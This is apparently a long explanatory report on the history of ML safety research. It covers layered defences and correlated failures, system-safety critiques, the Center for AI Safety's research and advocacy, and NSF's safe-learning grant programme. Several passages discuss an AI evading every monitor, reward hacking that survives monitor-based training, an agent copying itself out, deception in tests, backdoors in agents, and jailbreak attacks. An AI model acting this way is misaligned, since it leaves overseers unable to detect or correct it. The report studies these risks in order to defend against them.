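Hendrycks and colleagues use the Swiss cheese model to recommend several layers of defence. Each layer has flaws, like the holes in a slice of cheese, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. The layers for an AI developer include safety culture, anomaly detection, information security, transparency and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

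Suppose a company has four layers and each misses 10% of dangerous events. If the misses are independent, all four fail together with probability 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a shared cause defeats all four layers 1% of the time. The probability that an event gets through becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.0101,

or about 1 in 100. A fifth layer with the same weakness would lower the figure only from 1.01% to 1.00%, whereas halving the shared cause would nearly halve it.

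Poor safety culture could be a common cause of failure in several defenses. If managers are determined to release a model on time, they may shorten the red team's work, ignore the anomaly detector's alarms and postpone a security fix. Culture is therefore an odd choice for a single slice in the Swiss cheese model, since it affects the size of the holes in all the others. Teaching notes on system safety from MIT OpenCourseWare list the neglect of common causes among the Swiss cheese model's limits, along with the assumption that accidents are random. Hendrycks's textbook also has a section on the limitations of such models.

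The layers are even less likely to fail independently if the AI adapts. Unlike gas leaking from a pipe, a capable AI might look for the one action in 10,000 that every layer misses. Training can have a similar effect even if the AI has no such intention. METR warned that penalising the reward hacking a monitor catches also rewards the hacking it misses. If developers train a model against all four layers, the bad behaviour that survives will be whatever they all miss, and miss rates measured on ordinary failures will no longer apply.

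Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate this. They advise developers to think like attackers, and warn that clever adversaries or correlated failures can turn apparently harmless errors into disasters. Some of their other design principles depend less on catching bad behaviour. Under the principle of least privilege, for instance, an agent gets only the access its task requires. An agent with no internet connection cannot send a copy of itself to an outside computer, even if it has fooled every monitor. This protection ends if the agent gains a connection, which many useful agents need.

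### Learning from accidents that must not happen

Industries have traditionally become safer by investigating accidents. Understanding Society's *System safety engineering* (2014) explains that the engineer Nancy Leveson calls this approach "fly-fix-fly" and considers it unacceptable for nuclear weapons, reactors or air traffic control. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise want regulators to write rules for AI before a catastrophe happens.

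Engineers would need about 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the annual chance of one is below 1 in 10,000. Because a clean record would take far too long to provide reassurance, high-reliability organisations study near misses, which are much more common. The table shows how many of 1,000 dangerous events would get past the four layers in the earlier example.

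| Events that get past | Independent layers | With the 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| The first layer | 100 | 109 |
| The first two | 10 | 20 |
| The first three | 1 | 11 |
| All four | 0.1 | 10 |

If the layers were independent, the company would see the second or third layer stop many events long before one got through, and could repair the holes. But about 11 events get past three layers when there is a shared cause, and 10 of those also get past the fourth. The shared cause itself produces almost no near misses, so the company may see no clear sign of it before a catastrophe happens.

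Red teams can look for shared causes by checking whether one trick defeats several layers. Hendrycks and colleagues add that deception in a small model might be a warning about larger models that hide it better. Studying small failures is a reasonable way to learn without a disaster, but only if they have the same causes as the large ones. This approach also assumes that a system behaves in tests as it would elsewhere, which Dalrymple and colleagues doubted for deceptive systems.

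### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson argues that accidents happen when the whole system, including operators, managers and regulators, fails to enforce the constraints that keep it safe. She rejects the idea that an accident is a chain of events starting from a single root cause. Safety is an "emergent" property, which means it depends on how the parts work together and nobody can find it by inspecting one part.

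*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* adopts this view and uses it to defend indirect research. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that if accidents have many interacting causes, not every project should have to address a specific failure. A project may help by making safety features cheaper, by improving researchers' attitudes to safety or by reducing "alarm fatigue", in which operators stop responding to frequent warnings. Their running example is anomaly detection, which they say has all three benefits and also identifies hazards and triggers fail-safes.

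Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, whose co-written reply to the 2016 agenda examined the Uber and Tesla crashes, draws a different lesson from Leveson's work than Hendrycks and Mazeika do. His *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) starts from the harm to avoid and works down to what each part of the system must do. Hendrycks and Mazeika start from one component, the anomaly detector, and ask how it might help the larger system. Their list of benefits is plausible, but one could write a similar list for almost any useful component. Whether a detector reduces alarm fatigue depends on how many false alarms it raises and what operators have to do about them, which a benchmark score does not show.

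In Leveson's method, whoever controls a process needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the process, accurate information about it, and a model of how it behaves. Dobbe applies these four conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, based partly on an automated risk classification. The authorities could affect the families, many of whom fell into debt or lost their homes. But the classification relied on illegitimate information, no part of it represented what a false accusation would do to a family, and no constraint ruled out unjustified accusations. Such a constraint would have required, among other things, a proper way to appeal.

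The same conditions apply surprisingly well to rogue AI. An AI can give its developers false information by deceiving them and reduce their ability to intervene by gaining power. A forum post that shares the title of Leveson's best-known book, *Engineering a Safer World*, applies this approach to loss of control over AI. It cites her warning that delays can disrupt control, which is a serious problem when safety standards can take years and developers release new models every few months.

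However, these methods require written constraints, and that requirement transfers least easily. Joshua Achiam, who co-wrote the Safety Gym benchmark, complained in 2021 that people worried about existential risk had rejected other fields' safety practices wholesale. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a belated response to Achiam, observes that almost nobody in alignment proposes writing a specification. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cautions that traditional software safety relies on people having explicitly programmed how the system controls its behaviour. Nobody has done that for a trained network. Engineers can still use Leveson's approach to constrain what surrounds the network, such as its permissions and the people who supervise it.

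### Dobbe on reliability and general-purpose AI

Dobbe (2025) argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that much of the field confuses safety with reliability. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still help a government persecute people, so reliability is not sufficient for safety. It is not necessary either, because pilots fly safely with imperfect weather forecasts by checking them against new measurements and adjusting their route. But the pilot example depends on someone being able to notice and correct the error, an ability people fear losing with a deceptive or very fast AI.

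Dobbe also calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. A safety claim makes sense only for a particular use in a particular setting, but companies build general-purpose models for uses they cannot list. For critical work, Dobbe would often choose a simpler system that engineers can analyse, or no AI.

This argument is strong for hospitals and power grids, where the buyer can choose something else, but weaker for the dangers that most concern Hendrycks. A model that can design a pathogen is hazardous in almost any setting where a malicious person can access it, just as a toxic chemical is hazardous before anyone decides where to store it. A regulator would need to know about that ability even if no hospital bought the model. The idea of an inherent hazard, which Hendrycks and Mazeika also took from engineering, describes such cases better than Dobbe's general rule.

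### The same disasters, different lessons

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses many of the same disasters to reach different conclusions. Kroll and colleagues argue that people usually knew of the danger and their organisations did not act on it, so most disasters are not freak results of unforeseeable interactions. The title refers to AUC, a common score for how well a classifier performs, and to *Unsafe at any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on carmakers who blamed drivers for crashes.

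The two accounts of Chernobyl show the disagreement most clearly. Hendrycks and colleagues present it as a catastrophe without competitive pressure, in which a poorly prepared night shift mishandled a safety test. Kroll and colleagues explain that the test fell to the night shift because managers had delayed it for many hours to keep the reactor supplying power to factories that had end-of-quarter production targets. The Soviet leadership had also been pushing the nuclear industry to build faster for years, so there was plenty of pressure even without a foreign rival.

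Hendrycks and colleagues use Chernobyl and the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger to argue that removing competition would not be enough to prevent accidents. That may be true, but they also report that NASA's wish to keep up the pace of launches had taken priority over safety. Both disasters suggest that schedules and targets can cause much of the harm that people attribute to races, and a company without rivals could still set them. This weakens the separation between the AI race and organisational risks.

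Kroll and colleagues are also more sceptical about culture as a remedy. They warn against treating it like an operating system that managers can install. Experiments with appointed devil's advocates, for example, find limited effects when the dissent is not genuine. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's test showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank, so the bank changed the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. An AI company could similarly change the assumptions behind an evaluation that gave an unwelcome result.

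They think it helps if leaders make a commitment before the difficult decision arrives. Large internet companies do this with an "error budget". If a service promises to be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and once it has used up those minutes, its engineers can delay new features. Leaders can usually override the rule, but the company deliberately makes this difficult. The fictional chief risk officer had no such rule. However, an error budget allows a certain number of failures, so a company could apply it to near misses but not to catastrophes.

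Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of existential risk from AI, partly because it draws attention away from systems already in use. They also cite Hendrycks's 2021 work, along with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, as assuming that AI is so new that safety must be reinvented from scratch. That describes Hendrycks poorly, since he had already drawn on engineering in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and relied on Leveson a year later. The importance of organisations also doesn't show that future systems will be harmless, since an organisation that ignores warnings about a bank might also ignore warnings about a dangerous AI. But Hendrycks and Kroll's group do have different priorities. Hendrycks writes that the textbook leaves many present harms, including privacy breaches and harmful malfunctions, to other authors to focus on new, large-scale risks.

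Kroll and colleagues also divide the field differently from either side of the debate over accidents and alignment. They group robustness and alignment together as work on components, which they say is necessary but cannot establish that a system is safe. On this view, the important division is between research on models and research on the organisations that build and use them.

The two camps agree most closely on what a company should have to prove. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to provide positive evidence of safety instead of waiting for critics to find a danger. Kroll and colleagues favour assurance cases, in which a company makes specific claims about a system, gives evidence for each, and names the people responsible for challenging the claims. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies experience from aircraft flight control to AI companies'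 safety frameworks. An assurance case can cover a hospital's triage software or a model that might help someone build a weapon, provided the people who challenge it have the authority to stop a release.

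## The Center for AI Safety's move into public advocacy

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) began by trying to draw machine learning researchers into safety work. About a year later it was warning the public about human extinction, and in November 2026 its director, Dan Hendrycks, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. CAIS may have changed its aim, or only the people it was trying to convince.

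### Free computing for academics

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), based in San Francisco, formed in 2022, according to Cause IQ, a database of US non-profits. The early projects on its *CAIS Field Building* page include a workshop at NeurIPS, a competition to detect trojans in neural networks, and prizes for work on attacks that go beyond small changes to an image. These subjects came from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, and a researcher could work on any of them without having a view about extinction.

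In February 2023 CAIS began offering academics free use of a computing cluster. Safety research on large models requires running them, which takes expensive chips that most university laboratories lack. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page, the cluster had 256 A100s, a type of Nvidia processor widely used to train AI, and a support team. The page referred applicants to the 2021 paper and the ML Safety course for suitable topics.

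By November 2023, about 200 people had used the cluster for 63 projects and produced 32 papers, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #28* (2023). A year later, the totals were around 350 researchers and 109 papers (*AISN #45*, 2024). The projects ranged from detecting Android malware to detecting lies by language models. One team showed that a few hundred dollars of extra training could make Meta's Llama 2 refuse fewer than 1% of harmful requests. The users included Krueger, who has complained about the dilution of "AI safety".

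In a CAIS survey, 70% of the laboratories that replied said their project would have been impossible at its current scale without the cluster, and the rest said it had sped up their work considerably. People who receive free computing have reason to rate it favorably, but a university group without such chips could hardly have done some of these experiments. CAIS has since restricted new outside applications to researchers with safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. By November 2026, CAIS was describing a cluster of 80 A100s, less than a third of the earlier number.

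### From blurred photographs to weapons knowledge

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has moved its own research away from classifier reliability. Its *CAIS AI Safety Research* page lists 38 technical papers, including some that Hendrycks wrote before CAIS existed, and labels most of them by topic.

| Years | Technical papers listed | Labelled robustness or anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | 8 | 8 |
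| 2020–2022 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023–2024 | 12 | 7 |
| 2025–2026 | 11 | 1 |

The counts understate the change because the meaning of "robustness" also shifted. In 2019 it referred to tasks such as recognising a dog in a foggy photo. By 2023 it usually meant resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. In July 2023, CAIS researchers and others published an automated attack that got GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2 to produce harmful output such as bomb-making instructions. In 2024 CAIS published a defence called circuit breakers, which interrupts a model when it starts to produce output that would help a criminal. In a competition with cash prizes, participants needed 20,000 attempts to jailbreak a model trained this way.

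Several of its best-known benchmarks also concern misuse. HarmBench standardises automated attacks on a model and measures how often the model refuses harmful requests. According to CAIS, the US and UK AI safety institutes relied on it when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark contains more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions related to dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. A high score suggests that a model may have such knowledge, and a developer who tries to remove it can check whether the score falls while the model keeps its other abilities.

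CAIS has also helped to build tests of general ability, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions to which more than 1,200 people had contributed by the end of 2024. This is slightly odd for an organisation that refuses to pursue safety by making models more capable in general, because a hard test gives developers a target, even though it doesn't itself improve a model. CAIS argues that people cannot oversee AI effectively unless they can track what it can do. This seems right, but it doesn't prevent the tests from giving developers a target.

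The rule against capabilities externalities led to *Safetywashing* (2024), in which Hendrycks and others found that scores on most language model benchmarks, including many presented as measures of safety, rise with general ability and training compute. A company can therefore report progress on "safety" just by training a larger model. The MASK benchmark (2025) is designed to avoid this problem by measuring honesty separately from accuracy. Larger models were more accurate on it but no more honest, and many leading models lied when testers pressured them.

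### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023, CAIS published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page include Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Schulman, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and several professors at Chinese universities. CAIS verified each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

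The 2023 statement was almost entirely about extinction, which the 2015 open letter had not mentioned. Many of the same people signed both. According to the press release, no leaders from Meta signed the statement, although LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, had signed the 2015 letter.

The introduction to CAIS's statement says that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and expresses the hope that a short text would help. A forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, says more bluntly that the aim was to bring existential risk "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss in public without seeming eccentric. Hendrycks told Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. Only a year earlier, Hendrycks and Woodside had advised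 caution about shifting the limits of acceptable discussion.

The statement drew a large response for a single sentence. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at the issue very carefully, reporters asked the White House about it, and the president of the European Commission quoted the statement in full in her annual address. CAIS credits the statement with making extinction an acceptable subject. It probably helped, since politicians could now cite Hinton or Altman instead of a philosopher. But the public had started to worry before the statement appeared. ChatGPT had been out for six months, and the press release cites a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future.

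Critics of the focus on existential risk, such as Kroll and colleagues, think such warnings draw attention away from systems that already do harm. Hendrycks had tried to answer this objection in the press release, where he named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks and said governments and companies had to confront the risk of extinction as well. His position is reasonable, but the widely quoted sentence did not include it.

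Others suspected the signatories' motives. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that large companies were spreading fear of extinction, hoping for regulation that would burden their open-source competitors. This was easy to believe because the statement contained no specific demands on the companies whose leaders signed it.

### The Action Fund and SB 1047

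US tax law limits how much a charity can lobby. In July 2023, less than two months after the statement, CAIS's leaders formed the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a separate body that could lobby freely. Hendrycks became its unpaid president.

In 2024 the Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill introduced by California State Senator Scott Wiener. Outside groups in California often sponsor bills by helping to draft and promote them. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes, such as a mass-casualty attack, and to remain able to shut the models down. Hendrycks and colleagues had made much the same demand in 2023.

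CAIS reports that the bill's supporters included more than 70 academic researchers, more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, other unions and the National Organization for Women. Unions and women's groups work mostly on present harms, so at least some people concerned with those harms did not see catastrophic risk as a distraction. The legislature passed the bill, and more than 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September to ask him to sign it.

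Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of that month. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. Dobbe makes much the same argument about general-purpose AI. This argument is weakest for a model that can help design a pathogen, the kind of danger the bill addressed.

SB 1047 fits poorly with Ng's theory. OpenAI opposed the bill, although its chief executive had signed the statement on extinction risk. If the companies had wanted warnings about extinction to lead to heavy regulation, the bill was an opportunity to get it. They may have been hoping for weaker or federal rules, so the episode doesn't rule out self-interest, but it does suggest that CAIS was not simply acting for them.

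The Action Fund also organised a letter from members of both parties supporting $10 million for the US AI safety institute. It co-led another, from more than 80 technology organisations, asking Congress to fully fund the AI work of the government's standards agency. Both letters concerned the testing and measurement of AI, a much more modest aim than preventing extinction.

### What the money can show

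Lobbying cost little at first. The Action Fund took in $718,870 in 2023 and spent $139,139, mostly on pay, according to Intellispect's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Inc*, which reproduces the fund's tax filing. The fund had two employees and paid nothing to outside lobbyists. For the same year, Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, based on the charity's own filing, lists $2.8 million beside the charity's programmes for outside researchers. That is about 20 times what the Action Fund spent, though the fund existed for only half the year.

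Spending is a poor measure of CAIS's priorities, however. Its one-sentence statement cost almost nothing to produce, yet it made CAIS far better known than its expensive processors did. CAIS also categorizes its work inconsistently. Its review of 2023 counts the statement as advocacy, while its current website lists it among past field-building projects. A comparison of the advocacy and field-building budgets over time would therefore partly reflect how CAIS chose to label its work.

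Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* finds $13.0 million in grants to CAIS in tax filings for 2023 and 2024. About 70% came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which has long funded work on risks from advanced AI. OpenAI's non-profit gave $333,333 in 2024, which is under 3% of the total and too little to make CAIS dependent on OpenAI. The gift evidently did not stop the Action Fund from backing SB 1047 that year, though OpenAI opposed the bill.

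### Deterrence between states

In March 2025 Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. The paper treats AI far more capable than people as a national security problem and proposes a strategy for states that combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to build an AI that would give it lasting dominance, its rivals would face defeat if the project succeeded and perhaps disaster if its builders lost control. The rivals would therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project by hacking it or, in the extreme, attacking its data centres. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from trying. Nonproliferation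 is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, who are harder to deter. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

A decisive advance in AI might be harder to recognize than a missile attack, which weakens the analogy with nuclear weapons. The advance might consist of better software on existing computers, and a rival might notice it too late or attack a harmless project by mistake. The strategy also requires governments to share an understanding of which projects are intolerable, but they have good reasons to leave that vague.

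*AI Deterrence by Betrayal*, a CAIS paper from May 2026, considers a subtler form of sabotage, in which a rival induces a country's AI agents to act against their owners. These agents become worth subverting as companies and armies come to rely on them. This is the backdoor of 2021 on a much larger scale, since a hidden trigger might disable part of an army. A method for finding planted behaviour would help in both cases, so ordinary security research is still relevant to the strategic argument here.

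### The call for a pause

By late 2026 Hendrycks wanted something much stronger than SB 1047. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at a *New York Times* conference in November he proposed an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Companies could go on selling access to their existing models, and narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would be exempt. Hendrycks said that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was necessary. He had advised several AI companies on safety until hours before the panel.

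On the same panel, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". The strength of this objection depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs. The largest training runs take place in a few data centres, which inspectors could monitor without monitoring everybody else. If better methods let people train dangerous models on modest equipment, inspectors would have to look in many more places, and Hodak's objection would become much stronger the longer the pause lasted.

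Part of the safety movement had considered CAIS too mild. In March 2023, two months before the statement, Yudkowsky had demanded in *TIME* magazine an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. The statement's request that governments make extinction risk a priority was modest by comparison, and SB 1047 would have let companies keep building larger models as long as they had a plan. Hendrycks has now moved close to Yudkowsky's position. He cited the companies' resistance to milder rules, a political argument that leaves open whether those rules would have worked. Safety advocates still disagree about tactics. The lead story in the 10 November issue of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* was the success of pro-regulation candidates in the US midterm elections, and the issue also covered a clash over strategy among safety advocates.

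Hendrycks has also become more hostile to people inside the companies. In *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay for the online magazine *AI Frontiers*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that some utilitarians at these companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. In April, CAIS had published a study of what it calls functional wellbeing, which found that models behave as though some experiences are good for them and others bad. The study is compatible with the essay, since one can measure an AI's apparent wellbeing without ranking it above human survival. Together they show that CAIS's interests now extend far beyond classifiers.

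### Whether the aim changed

Most of the evidence that CAIS's aim changed from reliability to catastrophe comes from its technical work and from what Hendrycks wrote for other researchers. The early papers are about noise, blur and unfamiliar images, and none of the first competitions required participants to think about extinction. Anyone who knew CAIS only through these papers and competitions would have seen the May 2023 statement as an abrupt change of subject.

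The documents on motive contradict this. Hendrycks and Woodside reported in 2022 that Hendrycks had gone into AI to reduce existential risk, and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* appeared in the year CAIS was founded. The research list also shows no break in 2023. Work on machine ethics began in 2020, and seven of the twelve technical papers from the two years in which CAIS turned to public campaigning are still labelled robustness or anomaly.

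On 28 May 2023, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published Hendrycks's summary of the 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. The summary begins with the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, then discusses tilted stop signs and how to make "high-consequence failures" less likely. It lists power-seeking among research directions but never mentions extinction. Two days later, CAIS released its statement on extinction risk. Hendrycks's aim would not have changed in two days, so the difference must come from the audience he was addressing.

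This is more conclusive for Hendrycks than for everyone around CAIS. A professor who used the cluster to study malware, for example, may never have shared Hendrycks's reasons. Besides the audience, Hendrycks's view of what would reduce the risk also changed. In 2021 he wanted thousands more researchers. By the end of 2023, CAIS held that neither research nor regulation was sufficient alone, and three years later Hendrycks wanted to stop the largest training runs. CAIS still calls itself a "research and field-building nonprofit" on its *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* page, where advocacy comes third in its mission.

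The plan still included accident research. When asked what companies would do during a pause, Hendrycks suggested that they make their models more reliable, fix jailbreaks and backdoors, and help repair critical infrastructure. Most of this work was already on the 2021 list, but he no longer seems to believe that researchers can finish it while the companies keep training larger models.

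## Who has paid for academic ML safety research

University researchers depend on grants to pay students and buy equipment, so funders can influence which problems they choose. Academics' grants for safety research have come from public agencies, AI companies and philanthropists worried about catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety also lent academics computing power. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation, which funds basic research in most sciences, opened a joint programme with two philanthropies. One of the philanthropies was paying to reduce catastrophic risk, but most of the first grants went to research on robots and control systems.

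### The first grants, in 2015

The open letter of January 2015 led to a grant competition at the Future of Life Institute. Nearly 300 applicants competed, and 37 teams were to share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Most of the money came from Elon Musk, and $1,186,000 came from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving and funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

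One project at MIRI was about aligning superintelligent systems. Thomas Dietterich, then president of a leading association of AI researchers, proposed to study how a learning system can notice that it is failing to cope with a new situation, a problem close to anomaly detection. He described it as work on "unknown unknowns", meaning aspects of the world that a system's designers have not anticipated at all.

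Open Philanthropy classed AI as a global catastrophic risk, but it valued the competition as a way to fund mainstream academics. It listed robustness to changes of context and calibration of uncertainty among the directions it found promising, "though with low confidence". Its staff also reviewed applications with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who became lead author of the 2016 agenda a year later, and they attended the meeting where the awards were decided.

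Open Philanthropy admitted that some projects would probably have found funding elsewhere. It did not consider this a major concern, since it also wanted academics to feel that the field was worth entering. The small budgets may have worked against that aim. The organisers told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong applicants withdrew. Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly why deep learning was under-represented among the winners.

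### An NSF programme with a philanthropic partner

NSF published the call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, on 27 February 2023. It planned to spend $20 million in two annual rounds, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of that total and filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The third partner was Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

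The forum announcement *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* thanks Open Philanthropy for support "essential to creating this opportunity" and mentions a year of negotiation. One commenter cited an estimate that worldwide spending on AI safety in 2020 was only $10–50 million.

NSF chose which proposals to fund. The two philanthropies could observe the review process and read reviews with the reviewers' names removed, but their employees could not take part in any proposal. Once the competition opened, they therefore had much less influence than Open Philanthropy had in 2015. If they steered the research, they must have done so mainly through the terms of the call for proposals.

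Those terms have much in common with Hendrycks's programme. The abstract of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* opens with the observation that machine learning systems are growing rapidly in size, acquiring new capabilities and entering high-stakes settings. NSF's call opens with the same three points about AI systems, in the same order and nearly the same words. NSF then asks for robustness to extreme events and monitoring for anomalous behaviour, which match the first two of the paper's four areas. NSF does not credit the paper for this wording in the call, and neither document explains the resemblance.

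NSF also refused to fund proposals that would improve safety mainly by improving standard measures such as accuracy. The forum announcement describes this as a ban on research with high capabilities externalities, but a commenter objected that the two rules are different, and that reading fits NSF's wording better. NSF's rule concerns how the research improves safety, while Hendrycks and Woodside's rule concerns its side effects on capabilities. For example, a better tool for understanding how models work could satisfy NSF's rule by improving safety directly, but might break the other rule because it could also help companies build more powerful models.

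NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which made its scope much narrower than the 2021 paper's in that respect and ruled out much of the work on backdoors and hostile inputs. But its list of failures to prevent did include "competently achieving unintended objectives", which fits the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. The call's description of the programme mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence. NSF publicly explained the programme in terms of ordinary engineering, and Federal News Network described a plan to apply safety principles from bridges and aeroplanes to software.

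### What applicants had to show

NSF considered a fixed set of test examples too weak a basis for trusting a system in unfamiliar conditions. It also accepted that checking a learned component on every possible input might be impossible. It therefore asked applicants to do the following:

- say in plain English what safety would mean for the whole system, either mathematically or as something they could measure
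- list the assumptions about the environment under which the system would be safe
- provide a method for establishing how far the system had the property
- test the method in simulation, on prototypes and on working systems, which could be scaled-down versions

NSF called this "end-to-end" safety. Suppose a delivery robot's camera misses one person in 1,000, and its braking software fails in one of every 1,000 encounters with a person the camera has seen. The chance of hitting somebody in any one encounter is then at most

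0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002.

If the camera's figure comes from daytime tests and the camera misses one person in 50 at night, the limit at night is 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.021, about ten times higher. The braking software works as well as before, but the guarantee for the whole robot no longer holds. This is why applicants had to state their assumptions.

Evidence for such a guarantee, like a clean safety record, takes a long time to collect. To be 95% confident that the robot hits people in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters, a team would need about 300,000 encounters in a row without a collision. NSF expected applicants to rely heavily on systematically generated data from "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)" conditions.

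One winning team, Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, used "end-to-end" differently, to mean the whole process of designing and using a system (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*). They planned to train a four-legged rescue robot on the hazards they could foresee, have it detect unforeseen ones in use, and use the new data in the next design. A slip on an oily patch would teach the robot more than hours of walking on flat ground, and they wanted a theory for measuring how much more.

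Matni said, "I'm okay with losing a few robots." That is sensible in a laboratory, but Leveson considers this "fly-fix-fly" approach unacceptable for nuclear reactors.

### The first eleven projects

NSF made 11 awards in the first round, worth $10.9 million in total. It had expected to make about nine, for $10 million. The table sorts the 11 awards by main subject, using the summaries in NSF's announcement.

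| Main subject | Awards | Examples of what the teams planned |
|---|---|---|
| Control, robotics and reinforcement learning | 8 | A monitor that steps in when a home robot or self-driving car acts unsafely (Princeton); power systems that survive rare events (Virginia Tech and Berkeley) |
| Anomaly detection | 1 | Learning methods that recognise data unlike the training data (Wisconsin–Madison) |
| Generative AI | 2 | Checks and fail-safes for systems such as ChatGPT (Harvard); algorithms that verify limits on what a model generates (UCLA and Illinois) |

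The categories overlap, since several of the eight control projects also deal with distribution shift. A team at the University of Virginia, for example, planned to search for rare but realistic traffic situations that make driving software fail, then improve the software to prevent those failures. The team at Nebraska and Augusta wanted to combine yes-or-no safety checks with quantitative ones. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes the aim as preventing "accidental failures" such as collisions with cyclists and pedestrians.

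The two projects on generative AI come closest to alignment. Harvard's has "Near and Long Term" in its title, and the team wanted theoretical assurances that a system will not stray from its intended behaviour. The UCLA and Illinois team listed alignment with human values among its project's benefits, along with preventing discrimination. The announcement describes plans, so it shows what NSF chose to fund, but not how well the research turned out.

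### The workshop of 2025

In February 2025 the programme's investigators met other safety researchers for a day at the University of Pennsylvania. Most of the investigators came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, according to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025). The organisers invited specialists in language and machine learning theory to broaden the discussion.

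Alur and colleagues say the need for safety is particularly evident in robots and control systems. They consider it equally important for chatbots and medical advice, but "less well-defined". A drone is safe in one obvious sense if it never hits the ceiling, whereas for generative AI, safety might mean that a model never invents facts. Context also matters for robots, since spilling water in a laboratory does less harm than spilling it in the home of a person who needs assistance.

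This difference may help explain why control researchers won so many of the awards. NSF's call named medicine, criminal justice and finance, so the programme was not limited to machines that move. But NSF wanted a precise definition of safety. Control engineers often have one before they start, while chatbot researchers may need years to find one. The list of winners does not show whether language researchers applied and lost or did not apply.

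Participants grouped definitions of safety by whether they concerned a system's state, adversaries or the people around the system. They would call a model unsafe if it made a correct prediction for the wrong reasons. They also worried that designing for exaggerated worst cases could make a system so cautious that it became less safe. Their example of harm to a whole society was a fleet of self-driving cars that all act unsafely because of one software fault. Such a failure would do much more harm than a single crash, but far less than human extinction.

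One of the four working groups dealt only with attacks and defences, a subject that NSF had excluded two years earlier. The group wanted more research on backdoors that attackers plant in robots and AI agents by poisoning the training data. The exclusion was easier to defend for a robot in a laboratory than for an agent that reads web pages, because the agent can encounter hostile instructions during ordinary work. For such an agent, a guarantee that excludes attacks covers little of what might go wrong.

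Alur and colleagues argue that safety research suits public funding because companies struggle to profit from it. However, NSF set no further deadlines after the call's second round, and its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page now lists the programme as archived. The call covered only two years, so the programme appears to have ended as planned rather than been cancelled. The largest grants could last four years, so some projects may run until about 2028.

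### Larger sums and a different subject

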